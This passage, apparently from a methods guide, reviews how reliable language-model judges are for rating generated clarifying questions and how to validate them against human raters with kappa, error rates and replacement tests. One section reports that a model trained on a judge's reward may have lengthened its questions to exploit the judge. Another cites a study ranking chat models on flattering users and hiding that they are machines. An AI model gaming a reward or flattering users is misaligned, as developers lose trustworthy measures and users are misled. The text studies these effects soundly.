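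Hiding the models' names did little to prevent bias in the medical study. The judges didn't know who had written the answers, and when the researchers revealed the names, the bias shrank by about 8%. Labels had a large effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where ten models judged sets of story constraints that they and other models had selected from a shared pool. The selections contained no writing style to recognise, and the judges' preference for their own disappeared when they saw no labels. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

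The two experiments are consistent if style causes most of the bias when there are no labels. A ten-word clarifying question has less room for style than a page of medical advice. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference grew with output length on two benchmarks, which also suggests that judges are less biased on short questions. But this evidence isn't conclusive, and familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. Among the texts most predictable to the judge, the study's self-preference ratio, where 1 means none, was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions.

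Hard items can also make a judge falsely appear biased toward its own answers, because a model that gets an item wrong may also judge the same wrong answer to be correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

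The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a different family than any of the systems under test. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures preference at the family level for this reason, using judges that never score their own output. If the systems come from all the major families, an evaluator can use several judges and leave out each judge's verdicts on systems from its own family.

### Leniency, and why stable scores can be wrong

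In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each of 300 responses three times and gave nearly identical scores each time. Their average scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores from nine people, who rated each response from 0 to 100. The people agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' low correlations.

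LLaMA scored the responses 23 points higher than people did on average, and Qwen scored them 9.5 points higher. If a developer uses such a judge to discard every response scored below 60, a shift of 23 points lets through a response that people would score 37.

An evaluator can estimate the shift from a sample that people have rated and adjust the cutoff. But Qwen's scores were off by 18.6 points on average, so subtracting 9.5 from each would still leave an average error of at least 9 points. The remaining error varies from one response to the next, so no single correction can remove it.

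Repeating the judgement doesn't correct these errors, because the judges' scores hardly varied from one run to the next. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with human scores, so checking one judge against the other would have made the scores look closer to human judgement than they were.

The judges' agreement with people also varied greatly by task. The correlations were 0.592 for LLaMA and 0.678 for Qwen on factual questions, but only 0.156 and 0.132 on writing. Both judges are small, and the responses came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current large judges. Much of the raters' agreement may come from many of the responses being obviously bad.

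### The wording of the prompt

Rating one question at a time avoids errors caused by the order of the candidates, but the judge still chooses from a list of scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the scores in the rubric affects the ratings. Running the prompt with the scores in several orders and averaging the results corrects for this.

The amount of guidance in the prompt also affects a judge's scores. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, tested judges on deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. A minimal prompt produced higher scores than a prompt with eight reasoning steps in all nine combinations of judge and dataset. An evaluator who revises the prompt halfway through a project therefore can't compare the new scores with the old ones without rescoring the old outputs.

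To measure how sensitive a judge's scores are to prompt wording, an evaluator can score the same hundred questions with three or four prompts that mean the same thing. If changing the prompt shifts two systems' scores by 0.3 points, a 0.1-point difference between the systems is weak evidence that one is better.

### Anchoring on labels

Sometimes a label in the prompt already suggests a verdict. In Ravideshik and Kejriwal's main experiment, the judge saw two records and a system's decision, "match" or "no match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported the decision. One pair was the film *The Fast and the Furious* and the whole film series, which share a name and a director. The system correctly chose "no match", but the judge gave this decision only 3 out of 10.

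The researchers then reversed the system's decisions and left the evidence unchanged. The scores moved by more than two points for 53% to 99% of the pairs, and they moved most for the strongest judge. However, even a good judge should change its score when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one. The scores followed the new label clearly more than half the time in only a few settings, mainly one where the records had nearly identical names. The experiment shows that judges rely heavily on the label, but Ravideshik and Kejriwal note that this alone doesn't prove bias.

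The judge did better when the label was removed and it had to decide for itself whether the records matched. On data with distinctive names, it separated matching from non-matching pairs almost perfectly. But removing the label also changed the task from checking a decision to making one, so the label may not explain the whole improvement.

An evaluator can easily leave labels in the judge's prompt, such as the name of the system, a note that a person wrote one of the questions, a score from an earlier round, or the system's own explanation of why its question is useful. To test whether these labels affect the scores, the evaluator can swap them between questions and check whether the scores change with them. It is safest to delete any label the judge doesn't need.

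### Research questions: experts against judges

The closest large test of judges on generated questions concerns scientific research questions. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work that each paper builds on and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they address a gap in the literature.

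When the judges scored each question separately, GPT-5.5's best question averaged 2.98 for addressing a gap, while the authors' question averaged 1.98. For non-obviousness, both judges scored GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 27% of cases. This rose to 49% when the judges saw all the questions together.

Two experts then compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged only which question was less obvious:

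| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second expert | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

An expert and a judge agreed on 22% to 40% of pairs, depending on which expert and judge were compared. Random choices in the proportions shown in the table would have agreed on 19% to 36%, so a judge's verdict on a particular pair gave almost no information about an expert's. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs, against about 50% by chance, so they are also an unreliable standard for single pairs. But both experts tended to favour the authors, while both judges tended to favour the other side.

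The experts reported that many of the model's questions copied the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed close to the papers the model had read. When the researchers asked the judges directly whether a question depended too much on one paper, dataset or metric, the judges rated the authors' question less dependent in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. The judges could recognise narrowness but didn't lower a question's novelty score for it.

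Language-model judges may have rewarded narrow questions. When the researchers loosened the instructions for generating questions, Gemini's questions became as broad as the authors' by the judge's measure, but Gemini's originality scores fell from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still preferred the authors' questions in most cases.

The judges' verdicts on narrowness matched the first expert's choices in 72% and 76% of cases, and Sinhahajari and colleagues argue from this that narrowness closely tracks the experts' opinions. The verdicts matched the second expert's choices in only 46% and 50% of cases, no better than chance. Asking the judges about narrowness moves them towards the experts' overall preference, but their verdicts don't predict which question an expert will choose.

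The model had five attempts and the authors had one, which raises the model's win rate with any judge whose scores contain some noise. Self-preference can't explain why the Gemini judge preferred GPT-5.5's questions, because Gemini wrote out the authors' questions from their papers.

### Errors that matter most for questions

A judge with access to the answer may rate a vague question as answerable, just as an answering model can infer from the source what "it" means in "When does it open?" This is an inference about judges, because none of these studies measured the effect on vague questions directly. Ravideshik and Kejriwal did find that judges rely on familiar names. When they replaced the names in medical records with placeholders, scores fell by more than two points for 61% to 69% of the pairs in six of nine settings, and for 18% to 48% in the other three.

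To test whether a judge overlooks vagueness, an evaluator can take questions that the judge rated highly, delete the name or noun that makes each one specific, and check whether the scores fall. A possible remedy is to use two prompts. In the first, the judge sees only the question and writes down its interpretation. In the second, it checks that interpretation against the passage.

A judge also has no access to what the user knows or wants. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how much raters gain from the user's next message. They had crowd workers and a language model rate 100 system replies from conversations about films, on a scale from 0 to 100, with or without the message that followed. In one conversation, a user asks for something light but thought-provoking, similar to *Inception*, and the system recommends *The Matrix*.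 The user replies that this isn't what they had in mind and asks for films by Christopher Nolan. Workers who saw the user's response lowered their ratings for usefulness.

Workers who didn't see the user's next message often treated relevance and usefulness as the same thing. The message helped them separate the two, for example when a user replied that they had already seen a recommended film, which made the recommendation relevant but useless. It also improved agreement among workers when the request was vague or complex. The message changed the workers' ratings of usefulness and interestingness, but it changed the model's ratings mainly for relevance and interestingness. So a language-model judge that is given the user's reaction may not use it as people do.

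The study rated recommendations rather than questions, but the difficulty should be at least as great for clarifying questions, because they ask for information the system lacks. A judge that rates such a question before anyone has replied has to guess whether the user can answer it. An evaluator can describe the user in the prompt, for example as someone who has just read the word "defender" in a magazine, but the judge then rates the question for that invented person, and real users may know less.

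Finally, judges may give higher scores to specific, polished questions that take users more effort to answer. "Do you mean the personality type, the television series, the vehicle or the video game?" takes a second or two to answer. A more elaborate version might explain why the system is asking, describe each meaning and invite the user to say which aspect interests them most. This version contains more information and looks more helpful, but the user has to read it all and compose a reply.

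There is only indirect evidence that judges may overlook the effort a question demands of the user. Judges often prefer longer text, and in the research-question study they gave high marks to narrow questions with a professional form. In *AGENT-CQ*, the judge also preferred the longer questions, although those offered users more options and crowd workers preferred them too. None of these studies measured how much effort the questions required of users. An evaluator can add a separate criterion for effort, with levels such as "the user can reply with one word" and "the user has to look something up", and use a program to count the words. Scoring effort and usefulness separately lets the evaluator see when more useful questions also demand more effort.

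### When the judge's score becomes a reward

Judging errors become more serious when developers train a model on the judge's scores. Suppose a judge using a five-point scale adds 0.05 points for every extra word. This error cancels out when comparing two systems whose questions have the same average length. In training, however, ten extra words raise a question's score as much as a real half-point improvement, and adding words is probably easier to learn than asking about the right thing.

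Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a small Qwen model to ask clarifying questions in conversations about bookings. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward had two parts:

total reward = format reward + question reward

A program assigns the format reward. It gives 1 if the model puts its private reasoning and its question between the correct markers in the correct order, possibly partial credit if one part is missing, and 0 otherwise. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assigns the question reward. It scores the question's relevance, precision and clarity, specificity, logical connection to the conversation, and whether it moves the task forward.

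The average question grew steadily longer during training, from about ten tokens (words or parts of words). Acikgoz and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to ask richer questions. The model could also have learned what the judge scores highly, and length alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The judge's criteria include specificity but not the user's effort, so longer questions have an advantage.

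The reward also has no penalty for unnecessary questions. A response with reasoning but no question gets at most part of the format reward, so the model gets a higher reward by asking. The researchers acknowledge that in other settings this could lead the model to ask overly long or repetitive questions.

The trained model's task success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and its average conversation fell from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. Success was measured by actual bookings instead of the judge's opinion, so the longer questions were not just padding. But another version of the model, trained only on examples of successful conversations with clarifying questions and failed ones without them, reached 45.7% without using the judge's scores. The difference between the two is well within the margin of error, so the judge's reward may have added little to what the model learned from the examples.

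Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded the questions, wrote the training conversations, and played the user in the evaluation. As the simulated user, it may understand the questions more easily than a person would. Developers who use a judge as a reward can reduce these risks by penalizing each question and its length, and by using a different judge and real people in the final evaluation. They can also plot question length and human ratings over the course of training. If length keeps increasing after the ratings level off, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

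### Where judges do about as well as people

Model judges do much better on some tasks. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* notes that the strong judges in Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' 2023 study agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, despite the biases the study found.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal each scored 102 pairs of records without seeing the other's scores, and their kappa was 0.902. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 0.871 against the average of their scores, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.743. The same study found that judges relied heavily on labels, so a judge can have a measurable weakness and still agree with people nearly as well as a second person does. However, the two raters designed the study, and the average of two people's scores is an easier target than one person's. Much of the agreement also comes from telling matching pairs from non-matching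 ones. Among the matching pairs alone, the rank correlation between judges and people was only 0.23 to 0.41, partly because people gave almost all of them high scores.

Judges that disagree about single items can still produce reliable rankings of systems. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, ranked 26 chat models by how often they broke rules against behaviour such as flattering users or hiding that they are machines. The ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The best model broke the rules in 14% of checks and the weakest in about two thirds, and such wide differences make a stable ranking easier to achieve. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the judges also produced broadly similar rankings of the four summarising models, but the kappa between any two judges on individual comparisons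 was only 0.29 to 0.52.

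## Checking a model judge against people before relying on it

A model judge that agrees well with people on one task may agree badly on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 language models rate items that people had already rated in 20 datasets, mostly with the instructions the human raters had received. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.78 for generated recipes but only 0.22 for Persona Chat, a set of chatbot conversations. Disagreement among people doesn't explain the gap, because a single person's ratings correlated at 0.65 with the combined human ratings for recipes and at 0.61 for Persona Chat. All the models also agreed with people less on machine-written text than on human-written text, and generated questions are machine-written.

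An evaluator therefore has to check the judge on the project's own questions. The evaluator draws a sample with enough bad questions, has several people rate it, and measures how well they agree. The evaluator then compares the judge's ratings with theirs, looks at each kind of error, and decides which tasks the judge can do.

Suppose a conference assistant suggests questions to attendees, and its developers want to know what share of the questions can be answered from the conference guide. A model judge labels each question answerable or unanswerable. To check the judge, the developers have people label 100 of the same questions.

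### Drawing the sample

A random sample shows how often the judge errs in normal use, but it contains few bad questions when the generator is good. In the example, people call 90 of the 100 questions answerable, which leaves only ten for measuring how often the judge recognises a bad one. If the judge catches a fifth of bad questions, the evaluator needs about 60 of them to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. With one bad question in ten, people would have to label about 600 questions to find that many.

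The evaluator can reduce this work by using the judge's verdicts to choose which questions people label, as long as the calculation corrects for that choice. Suppose the judge has labelled 2,000 suggested questions and rejected 100. People then label all 100 rejected questions and a random 300 of the 1,900 accepted ones, and find 40 unanswerable questions in the first group and 25 in the second. Each accepted question in the sample represents 1,900/300, or about 6.3 questions, so the judge accepted roughly 158 unanswerable questions in all. It therefore caught 40 of about 198, or 20%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 40 of 65, or 62%. The weighted estimate has about half the margin of error of one based on 400 randomly chosen questions.

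Deliberately spoiled questions are easy to make, but a judge's results on them should be reported in a separate column. The PMAN study found that a judge can easily reject these questions and still miss many of the bad ones that real systems write.

An evaluator who revises the judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes also needs a second set of labelled questions for the final check, because a prompt adjusted to one sample will usually do better on that sample than on new questions.

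### Whose ratings count

At least three people should label every question independently. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that with only two, the evaluator can tell which person the judge resembles more, but not whether it follows a consensus.

The evaluator then measures how well the raters agree, using kappa or alpha. Low agreement suggests that the instructions are unclear or that the question the raters were asked has no shared answer. High agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the raters were the right people to ask.

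The clearest evidence for this comes from summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, using the same instructions. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 rate them too, and compared its scores with each panel's average. These are the Pearson correlations, averaged over the four criteria:

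| | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, with the panel's average | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One rater, with the rest of the same panel | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The judge agreed fairly well with the experts but very poorly with the crowd, so a developer's decision to use it would depend on which ratings they had. The crowd workers weren't answering at random, since each worker's ratings could be predicted quite well from the others'. A weak judge doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's just as badly, with correlations from 0.01 to 0.07. Larger versions of the model also agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowd.

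The experts and the crowd seem to have responded to different things. Which system wrote a summary explains about 27% of the variation in the experts' average scores and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which depended more on the article. Even if they are consistent, crowd ratings like these don't help in choosing between systems.

The experts' 0.76 is probably too high as a measure of independent agreement, because they saw each other's scores before a second round of scoring, as the QGEval raters did. Narayanan could not determine why the panels differ. The study covers one dataset and one family of models, and its findings about summaries may not apply to questions.

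It is also unsafe to assume that a model judge will agree more with experts than with non-experts. In the datasets with graded ratings that Bavaresco and colleagues used, every model agreed more with non-experts. However, the expert and non-expert ratings came largely from different tasks, which may explain part of the result.

Ratings of usefulness are especially prone to this problem. Suppose a company checks its judge of suggested questions against its own product staff and finds a correlation of 0.7. The judge's scores track what the staff consider a good next question, but customers may want to ask something else. The evaluator should name the panel next to every agreement figure for usefulness and, if possible, collect some ratings from users.

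Judges may agree much less with the people who took part in a conversation. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who had each reported afterwards how it went. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with these reports. The best judges correctly ordered over 90% of pairs that matched one of the most successful conversations with one of the least successful, but less than 70% of more ordinary pairs. Choosing the longer conversation was correct for 61% of the ordinary pairs.

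### Comparing the judge with the panel

In the example, the developers use the majority label of three raters as the panel's verdict. The judge accepts 95 of the 100 questions, and the verdicts compare as follows:

| | People: answerable | People: unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: answerable | 87 | 8 | 95 |
| Judge: unanswerable | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 89 questions. That sounds good, but a program that called every question answerable would agree on 90.

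Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. This gives a kappa of (0.89 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.21. Kappa also falls when one label dominates, so comparing 0.21 with a general scale of "fair" and "good" values makes little sense. The developers should instead calculate the judge's kappa with each rater, average the results, and compare that average with the kappas between raters on the same questions.

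*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison on 54 judges. Three experts had scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a correct answer, and the judges did the same. In the first step, 36 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. The second step compared each judge's average kappa with the kappas between experts, which averaged 0.80. Only 27 judges passed both steps.

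The second step catches judges that are consistently too harsh or too lenient. In the researchers' illustration, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low still has a correlation of 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The passing threshold is rough because it depends on the spread of the experts' kappas, and three experts give only three kappas. The high figures are also probably due in large part to the judges seeing the correct answer, and a judge of usefulness has no such answer to check against.

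Four of the 27 judges agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't necessarily make them better judges than an expert. People's scores have individual quirks, so a judge that always gives the most typical score will match individual people more often than those people match each other.

Questions that divide the raters can also make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to deciding whether a passage supports an answer. A Claude model's labels had an alpha of 0.72 with the majority label, compared with 0.70 among the people themselves, so the judge seems as good as a person.

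The judge disagreed with people on 11% of the items on which all five of them agreed. The people's overall alpha was low because of the disputed items, where it is hard to show that any judge is wrong. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, even a coin toss will match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. The developers of the conference assistant should look first at the unanswerable questions that all three raters rejected and the judge accepted, because those are its clearest mistakes.

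### Looking at each kind of error

The judge in the example rarely rejects answerable questions but accepts most unanswerable ones. Its sensitivity, the share of answerable questions it accepts, is 87/90, or 0.967. Its specificity, the share of unanswerable questions it rejects, is 2/10, or 0.2.

At these rates, using the judge as a filter would remove five of the 100 questions, three answerable and two unanswerable. Attendees would see the other 95, of which eight, or 8.4%, would be unanswerable, compared with 10% without the filter.

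The developers should then read all eleven disagreements. If, for example, five of the eight wrongly accepted questions contain an unclear "it", they could have the judge interpret each question before giving it the guide, and test the change on new questions. If the eight have nothing in common, a better prompt is less likely to help, and the developers may need a stronger model.

Some disagreements between the judge and the raters may not be mistakes. A question whose answer has to be inferred from the guide could reasonably get either label, unless the instructions cover inference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because one person may find both labels defensible. If raters have to choose one label, their ratings don't show that they would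 have accepted the other. When all three choose "answerable" and the judge chooses "unanswerable", the evaluator counts an error, even though every rater might have accepted the judge's label.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both the people and the judge to mark every label that could reasonably apply. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight models, the usual method of forcing a single choice sometimes led evaluators to select a judge 30% worse than the one they would have selected using the fuller labels. On a task about toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice. Mistral Small ranked second worst, but it was the best judge when the comparison included all the defensible labels.

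The toxicity result depends partly on how many people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. The researchers had to estimate this because the dataset contains only one label per rater. Claude did best if few would have accepted it, and Mistral Small did best if many would have.

It is simpler to write instructions that settle the doubtful cases in advance, or to add a "maybe" label for them. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with complete instructions led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings with incomplete instructions. Adding a sentence to the conference guide saying that simple inferences count as answers would probably help more than adding a third rater.

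### Totals and single questions

The judge caught only two of the ten bad questions, yet its total of 95% is just five points above the people's 90%, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the judge had wrongly rejected eight answerable questions instead of three, its total would have matched the people's exactly, but its kappa would have fallen to 0.11.

Elangovan and colleagues report a case in which one model judge came closer to people's overall preference rate, while another agreed with people more often on individual cases. Claude and GPT-4 each compared answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 38 cases. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 53% of them, the Claude judge in 45%, and the GPT-4 judge in 74%. But the GPT-4 judge matched the people's majority verdict in 61% of cases, and the Claude judge in only 50%. The GPT-4 judge was also comparing its own answers with another model's,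 which may explain why it preferred them so often.

An evaluator who only wants to rank systems should check whether the model judge and people put them in the same order, preferably with more than a handful of systems. If the judge will be used to filter questions, its agreement with people has to be checked on individual questions.

### Correcting the judge's total

If the evaluator only needs a total, knowing the judge's error rates makes it possible to correct one. The judge accepts most of the answerable questions and some of the unanswerable ones, so

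observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, the result is (0.95 + 0.2 − 1) / (0.967 + 0.2 − 1) = 0.15/0.167, or 90%. For these 100 questions, the formula must return the people's figure, because the error rates were calculated from the people's labels. It is useful when the judge labels questions that nobody has checked.

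Suppose the judge labels 2,000 new suggestions and again accepts 95%. The corrected figure is 90%, but it depends on a specificity estimated from only ten questions. If the judge had caught one of them instead of two, the specificity would be 0.1 and the formula would give 0.05/0.067, or 75%, which is 15 points lower because of a single verdict. With a specificity of 0.05, the estimate would be zero. Catching two out of ten is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.56, so the corrected figure means very little.

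The correction is unstable because the judge barely distinguishes good questions from bad ones. It accepts 97% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, and the formula divides by the difference between those rates, which multiplies any error in the numerator by six. If it rejected 80% of the bad questions (a specificity of 0.8), the formula would divide by 0.767 and the correction would be much steadier.

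Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, cite several methods for correcting or calibrating a model's labels, including work from 2025 and 2026. One simple way to combine a few human labels with many from a judge is to subtract the judge's average error:

estimate = judge's share on all questions − (judge's share − people's share on the labelled sample)

In the example this is 95% − (95% − 90%), which is again 90%. Because this calculation doesn't divide by a small number, the margin of error is only about 6.5 points. The 100 human labels alone also give 90%, with a margin of 5.9 points, so the judge's 2,000 extra labels made the estimate slightly less precise. If the judge had disagreed with people on only two questions, one in each direction, the margin would have fallen to about three points and the extra labels would have helped.

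Both corrections assume that the new questions resemble the labelled ones. If a new version of the generator makes subtler mistakes, the judge will miss more of them, and the old error rates will no longer apply.

Züfle and colleagues use a small set of human scores to correct judges that rate on a scale. They selected 32 of the recorded conversations as anchors. A new judge scores these, and the evaluator adjusts its scores so that their average and spread match the human ones:

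adjusted score = human average + (judge's score − judge's average) × (human standard deviation / judge's standard deviation)

If people's scores on the anchors average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge's average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, rescaling turns a judge's score of 4.6 into 3.8. This removes general leniency and makes scores from different judges comparable. It doesn't change the order of the questions, so it won't fix a judge that ranks them badly.

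The researchers then applied the adjustment to 200 calls in which a person dealt with an AI agent or a human agent about a flight. The judges' scores became three to ten times more similar to each other. But people had only compared these calls in pairs, not scored them, so there were no human scores to check the adjusted scores against. Similar scores also don't make the judges accurate. When choosing which agent had handled the task better, the best judge was right 65% of the time, the same as always choosing the shorter call, while people agreed with each other 84% of the time.

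### Testing whether the judge can replace a rater

Agreement scores alone don't show whether a model judge is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* provides a criterion, which is whether the judge represents the panel of human annotators as well as one of its members does. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have labelled the questions. The evaluator first compares Ann's labels and the judge's with those of Ben and Carla. She then calculates the share of questions on which the judge matches Ben and Carla at least as well as Ann does, and the share on which Ann matches them at least as well as the judge does.

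The judge beats Ann if its share is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost compared with a person. The researchers suggest 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If Ann is an expert and her share is 0.92, the judge's share must be significantly above 0.72. The evaluator repeats this for Ben and Carla, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

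Fifty to 100 labelled items were usually enough for this check. On nine of the study's ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some type of prompt, though the models did worse on aspects that required emotional or contextual understanding.

The basic version of the test can pass a judge that gives everything the same label. When 90% of the questions are answerable, a judge that always says "answerable" ties with the raters on most of them, and a tie counts in the judge's favour. The researchers found this problem in SummEval, where the consistency score was 5 for 89% of the summaries. The small model Mistral-v3 passed the test for consistency because it also nearly always gave a 5. The researchers suggest weighting each item by how rare its label is. In the conference example, each unanswerable question would count nine times as much as an answerable one.

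The test also requires the same people to label every question, which is often impractical with crowd workers. Omar and colleagues, some of whom designed the first test, removed this requirement. They draw three human labels for each question and calculate Krippendorff's alpha before and after replacing one of them with the judge's label. They repeat this 300 times with randomly resampled questions. The judge passes if it increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56 with the judge included.

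Alpha corrects for chance, so a judge that labels every question "answerable" no longer benefits from ties. If 10% of the questions are unanswerable and alpha among people is 0.60, such a judge would lower the mixed panel's alpha to about 0.27 and clearly fail the check.

Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 judges and 20 datasets, which gave only 201 combinations because not every model can handle images or sound. Judges that reasoned before answering passed in 35% of cases. Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge raised this to 47%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each extra prompt is another chance to pass on the same items. The task mattered most, with every judge passing on restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness or on a dataset about loneliness.

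One image dataset also had correct labels, so the researchers could check the test against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items were often enough for this test too, though yes-or-no labels need more. The researchers recommend using it only if the people's labels have an alpha of at least 0.2, because the permitted loss grows as people disagree more. In simulations, even random labels started to pass when alpha was below 0.1.

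A judge that passes either test can stand in for one member of this panel, but if the members are unreliable, the judge may be just as unreliable. QGEval's raters, for example, had a low alpha for answerability in their first round, so a judge could pass by being about as good as one of them working alone. Passing also doesn't show that the panel's opinion is the one that matters. If the panel includes several groups with different views, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group.

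### Deciding what the judge may do

The conference judge shouldn't be used to filter suggestions, because it lets through eight out of ten unanswerable questions. It would also make a bad training reward, since it would reward a generator for most of its unanswerable questions.

The judge's errors make it hard to compare two generators. Suppose 90% of one generator's questions are answerable and 80% of the other's. With its error rates, the judge would rate 95.0% of the first generator's questions and 93.3% of the second's as answerable, shrinking a ten-point difference to less than two points. To detect the difference reliably, the developers would need about 3,100 judged questions from each generator, compared with about 200 if people labelled them.

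Even then, the comparison is fair only if the judge makes each kind of error equally often for both generators. The error rates may differ if, for example, one generator comes from the same model family as the judge. The developers should therefore calculate them separately for each generator.

The judge could still help people decide which questions to review first. Two of the five questions it rejected were unanswerable, compared with ten of all 100, so a reviewer who starts with the rejected questions might find unanswerable ones about four times as fast. Five questions are too few to be sure of this, but if the pattern doesn't hold, the reviewer would lose only some time.

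A judge with the same sensitivity would be much more useful if it caught eight of the ten unanswerable questions. Filtering would then reduce the share of unanswerable suggestions from 10% to about 2%, but it would also remove three good questions in every 100. The developers could reasonably accept that loss for an assistant that shows only two or three suggestions at a time and has plenty to choose from. They would still need to test the judge on more than ten unanswerable questions to be confident of how often it catches them.

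The developers should repeat the check with new human labels whenever they change the generator or the judge's model or prompt. They should also label a small random sample of accepted questions from time to time, because the users' questions and the guide will change even if the software doesn't.

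## Measuring usefulness by what happens after the question is asked

Human raters and model judges have to guess whether a question will help, because they rate it before anyone has replied. An evaluator can instead ask a user, or a stand-in, the question and measure what changes. But search results, task completion, clicks and satisfaction don't always improve together, so whether a question counts as useful can depend on which of them the evaluator measures.

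### The expected gain from a question

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant about "defender". Half of the people who say this mean the vehicle, 30% the television series and 20% the personality type. An answer scores 1 if it fits what the user meant and 0 otherwise. If the assistant doesn't ask which one the user means, it does best by talking about the vehicle, which scores 0.5 on average.

If it first asks "Do you mean the vehicle?", half of the users say yes and get an answer worth 1. The others say no, and the assistant talks about the television series, which is right for another 30% of all users. The total is 0.8. "Do you mean the personality type?" raises the value only to 0.7, from the 20% who say yes and the 50% who say no and wanted the vehicle. In general,

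expected gain = Σ P(reply) × (value of the best answer after that reply) − (value of the best answer without asking)

Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III used this idea in 2018 to rank clarifying questions about posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Decision theorists call the idea the expected value of perfect information, where "perfect" means certain to be true.

Real replies are less reliable. If users answer the question about the vehicle wrongly 15% of the time, and each mistake leads to a wrong answer, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the gain from asking shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18. If users made mistakes more than 37.5% of the time, the assistant would do better not to ask.

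Answering also takes effort. If that effort cancels out 0.2 of the value of a good answer, the question is worth asking when replies are reliable but not when 15% are wrong. Evaluators rarely know these probabilities or how much the effort matters to the user, so they measure something they can observe instead.

### Better search results after the reply

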